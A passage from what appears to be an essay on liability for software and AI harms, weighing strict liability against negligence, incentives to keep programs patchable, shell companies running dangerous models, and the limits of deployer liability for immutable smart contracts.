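Making customers pay for the harm could encourage developers to keep their software patchable, even if developers were never liable themselves. In the example, a patchable program would save customers $8 million in expected liability. The developer could charge up to $8 million more for it, which would easily cover the $3 million cost of the channel.

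One commenter on the post points out another advantage of liability without fault. Under a negligence rule, a company that studies its system's dangers may create evidence against itself, which discourages it from studying them. A company that has to pay whether or not it was negligent has good reason to learn about those dangers. This matters for update channels because developers often learn from users' error reports that a system needs a patch.

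Other commenters object to extending the proposal to criminal law. One argues that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills but should not be punished as if they had bitten the victim. That objection doesn't apply to compensation. A more serious problem is that a business could set up a shell company with no assets to run a dangerous model, and an anonymous person running a copy at home may be impossible to find. Axios quotes the law professor Anat Lior as saying that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host or deploy models may also deserve a share.

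Making deployers liable would help least with immutable smart contracts, because there may be no business running them. A victim could sue the person who put the contract on the blockchain, but that is usually the developer, who may no longer control the contract or have the money to pay damages.
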